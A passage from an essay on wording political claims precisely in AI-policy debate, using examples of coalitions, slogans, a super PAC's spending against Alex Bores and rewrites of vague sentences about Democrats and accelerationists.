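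The newsletter discusses the attack as an example of AI populism, but notes that the attacker's exact motive is unknown. His writing on existential risk suggests that the AI safety label fits him at least as well. Someone who sympathised with one of these groups could easily assign him to the other.

People can avoid criticism by complaining that a label lumps different groups together. A commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay discussed on LessWrong, objected to talk of "a singular AI doomer movement" and doubted that there could be a single safety plan. That is a good answer to someone who blames every safety advocate for one group's plan, but it does little to answer criticism of a habit that many of them shared, such as their earlier reluctance to discuss slowing down AI development.

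Finally, a disagreement over tactics can look like a disagreement over aims. Gage describes a coalition of child-safety and digital-rights groups that agree on the need to hold technology companies accountable. Fairplay and Encode want companies to check users' ages, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology say this would put an identity checkpoint on the internet. One way to tell which kind of disagreement this is would be to ask the opponents whether they would accept a system that checked ages without identifying anyone. A group that objected only to the loss of privacy could accept it.

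In AI development, it would similarly help to ask whether an executive would pause if competitors did. Transformer describes protesters who ask chief executives to commit to a pause "if everyone else does too". An executive who refuses to stop alone may still share the protesters' aim, but probably doesn't if they would refuse even when competitors stopped too.

### Wording a claim

Writers can avoid most of these mistakes by naming the actor, the demand, the reason and the date.

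A label should refer only to the person or body that the evidence covers. "Labour", for instance, is too broad because it includes both the building unions that want data-centre jobs and the actors' and writers' unions that Gage describes as fighting for consent and payment when companies train AI on their members' work.

A demand should be stated as a specific action, because people use the same slogan for different policies. According to Gage, Andreessen Horowitz uses "democratise AI" to mean open models and deregulation, while AI populists use it to mean public ownership and access. "Accountability" can mean testing models or bringing antitrust cases.

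The writer should give the reason the actor has stated and note any doubts about it separately. If nobody knows the reason, the writer should leave it out rather than assume the actor shares the reasons of other members of the group. The date matters because people change their minds, as Yudkowsky did about superintelligence.

A group label is appropriate when the evidence covers the group, as in a representative survey or a complete list of votes. If a writer names actors separately but they share a funder or take instructions from the same organisation, the writer should say so, because readers could otherwise think the actors are independent.

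A summary of Doescher (2026), in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, provides a sentence to practise on: "Democrats marched in lockstep behind the leaders of the nation's frontier AI labs." It implies that the whole party took the same position and was following the executives. A more careful version would be:

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal regulation and a slower pace of AI development because he feared AI models could soon take over the internet. Many lawmakers also called for regulation that month.

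"Also" removes the claim that the lawmakers were following Amodei. The last sentence is still vague, and a writer with a list of the lawmakers should name them and say what each wanted.

An invented sentence makes the same kind of mistake about the other side: "Accelerationists, who want machines to replace us, spent millions to defeat Alex Bores." A writer could replace it with:

Think Big, a super PAC in the Leading the Future network, spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores in New York's June 2026 Democratic primary. In one advertisement, it argued that laws like his would create a chaotic patchwork of state rules.

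The new version doesn't mention machines replacing humanity because the spending isn't evidence that the donors want that. If a donor had said they wanted it, the writer could add the statement with the donor's name and the date.
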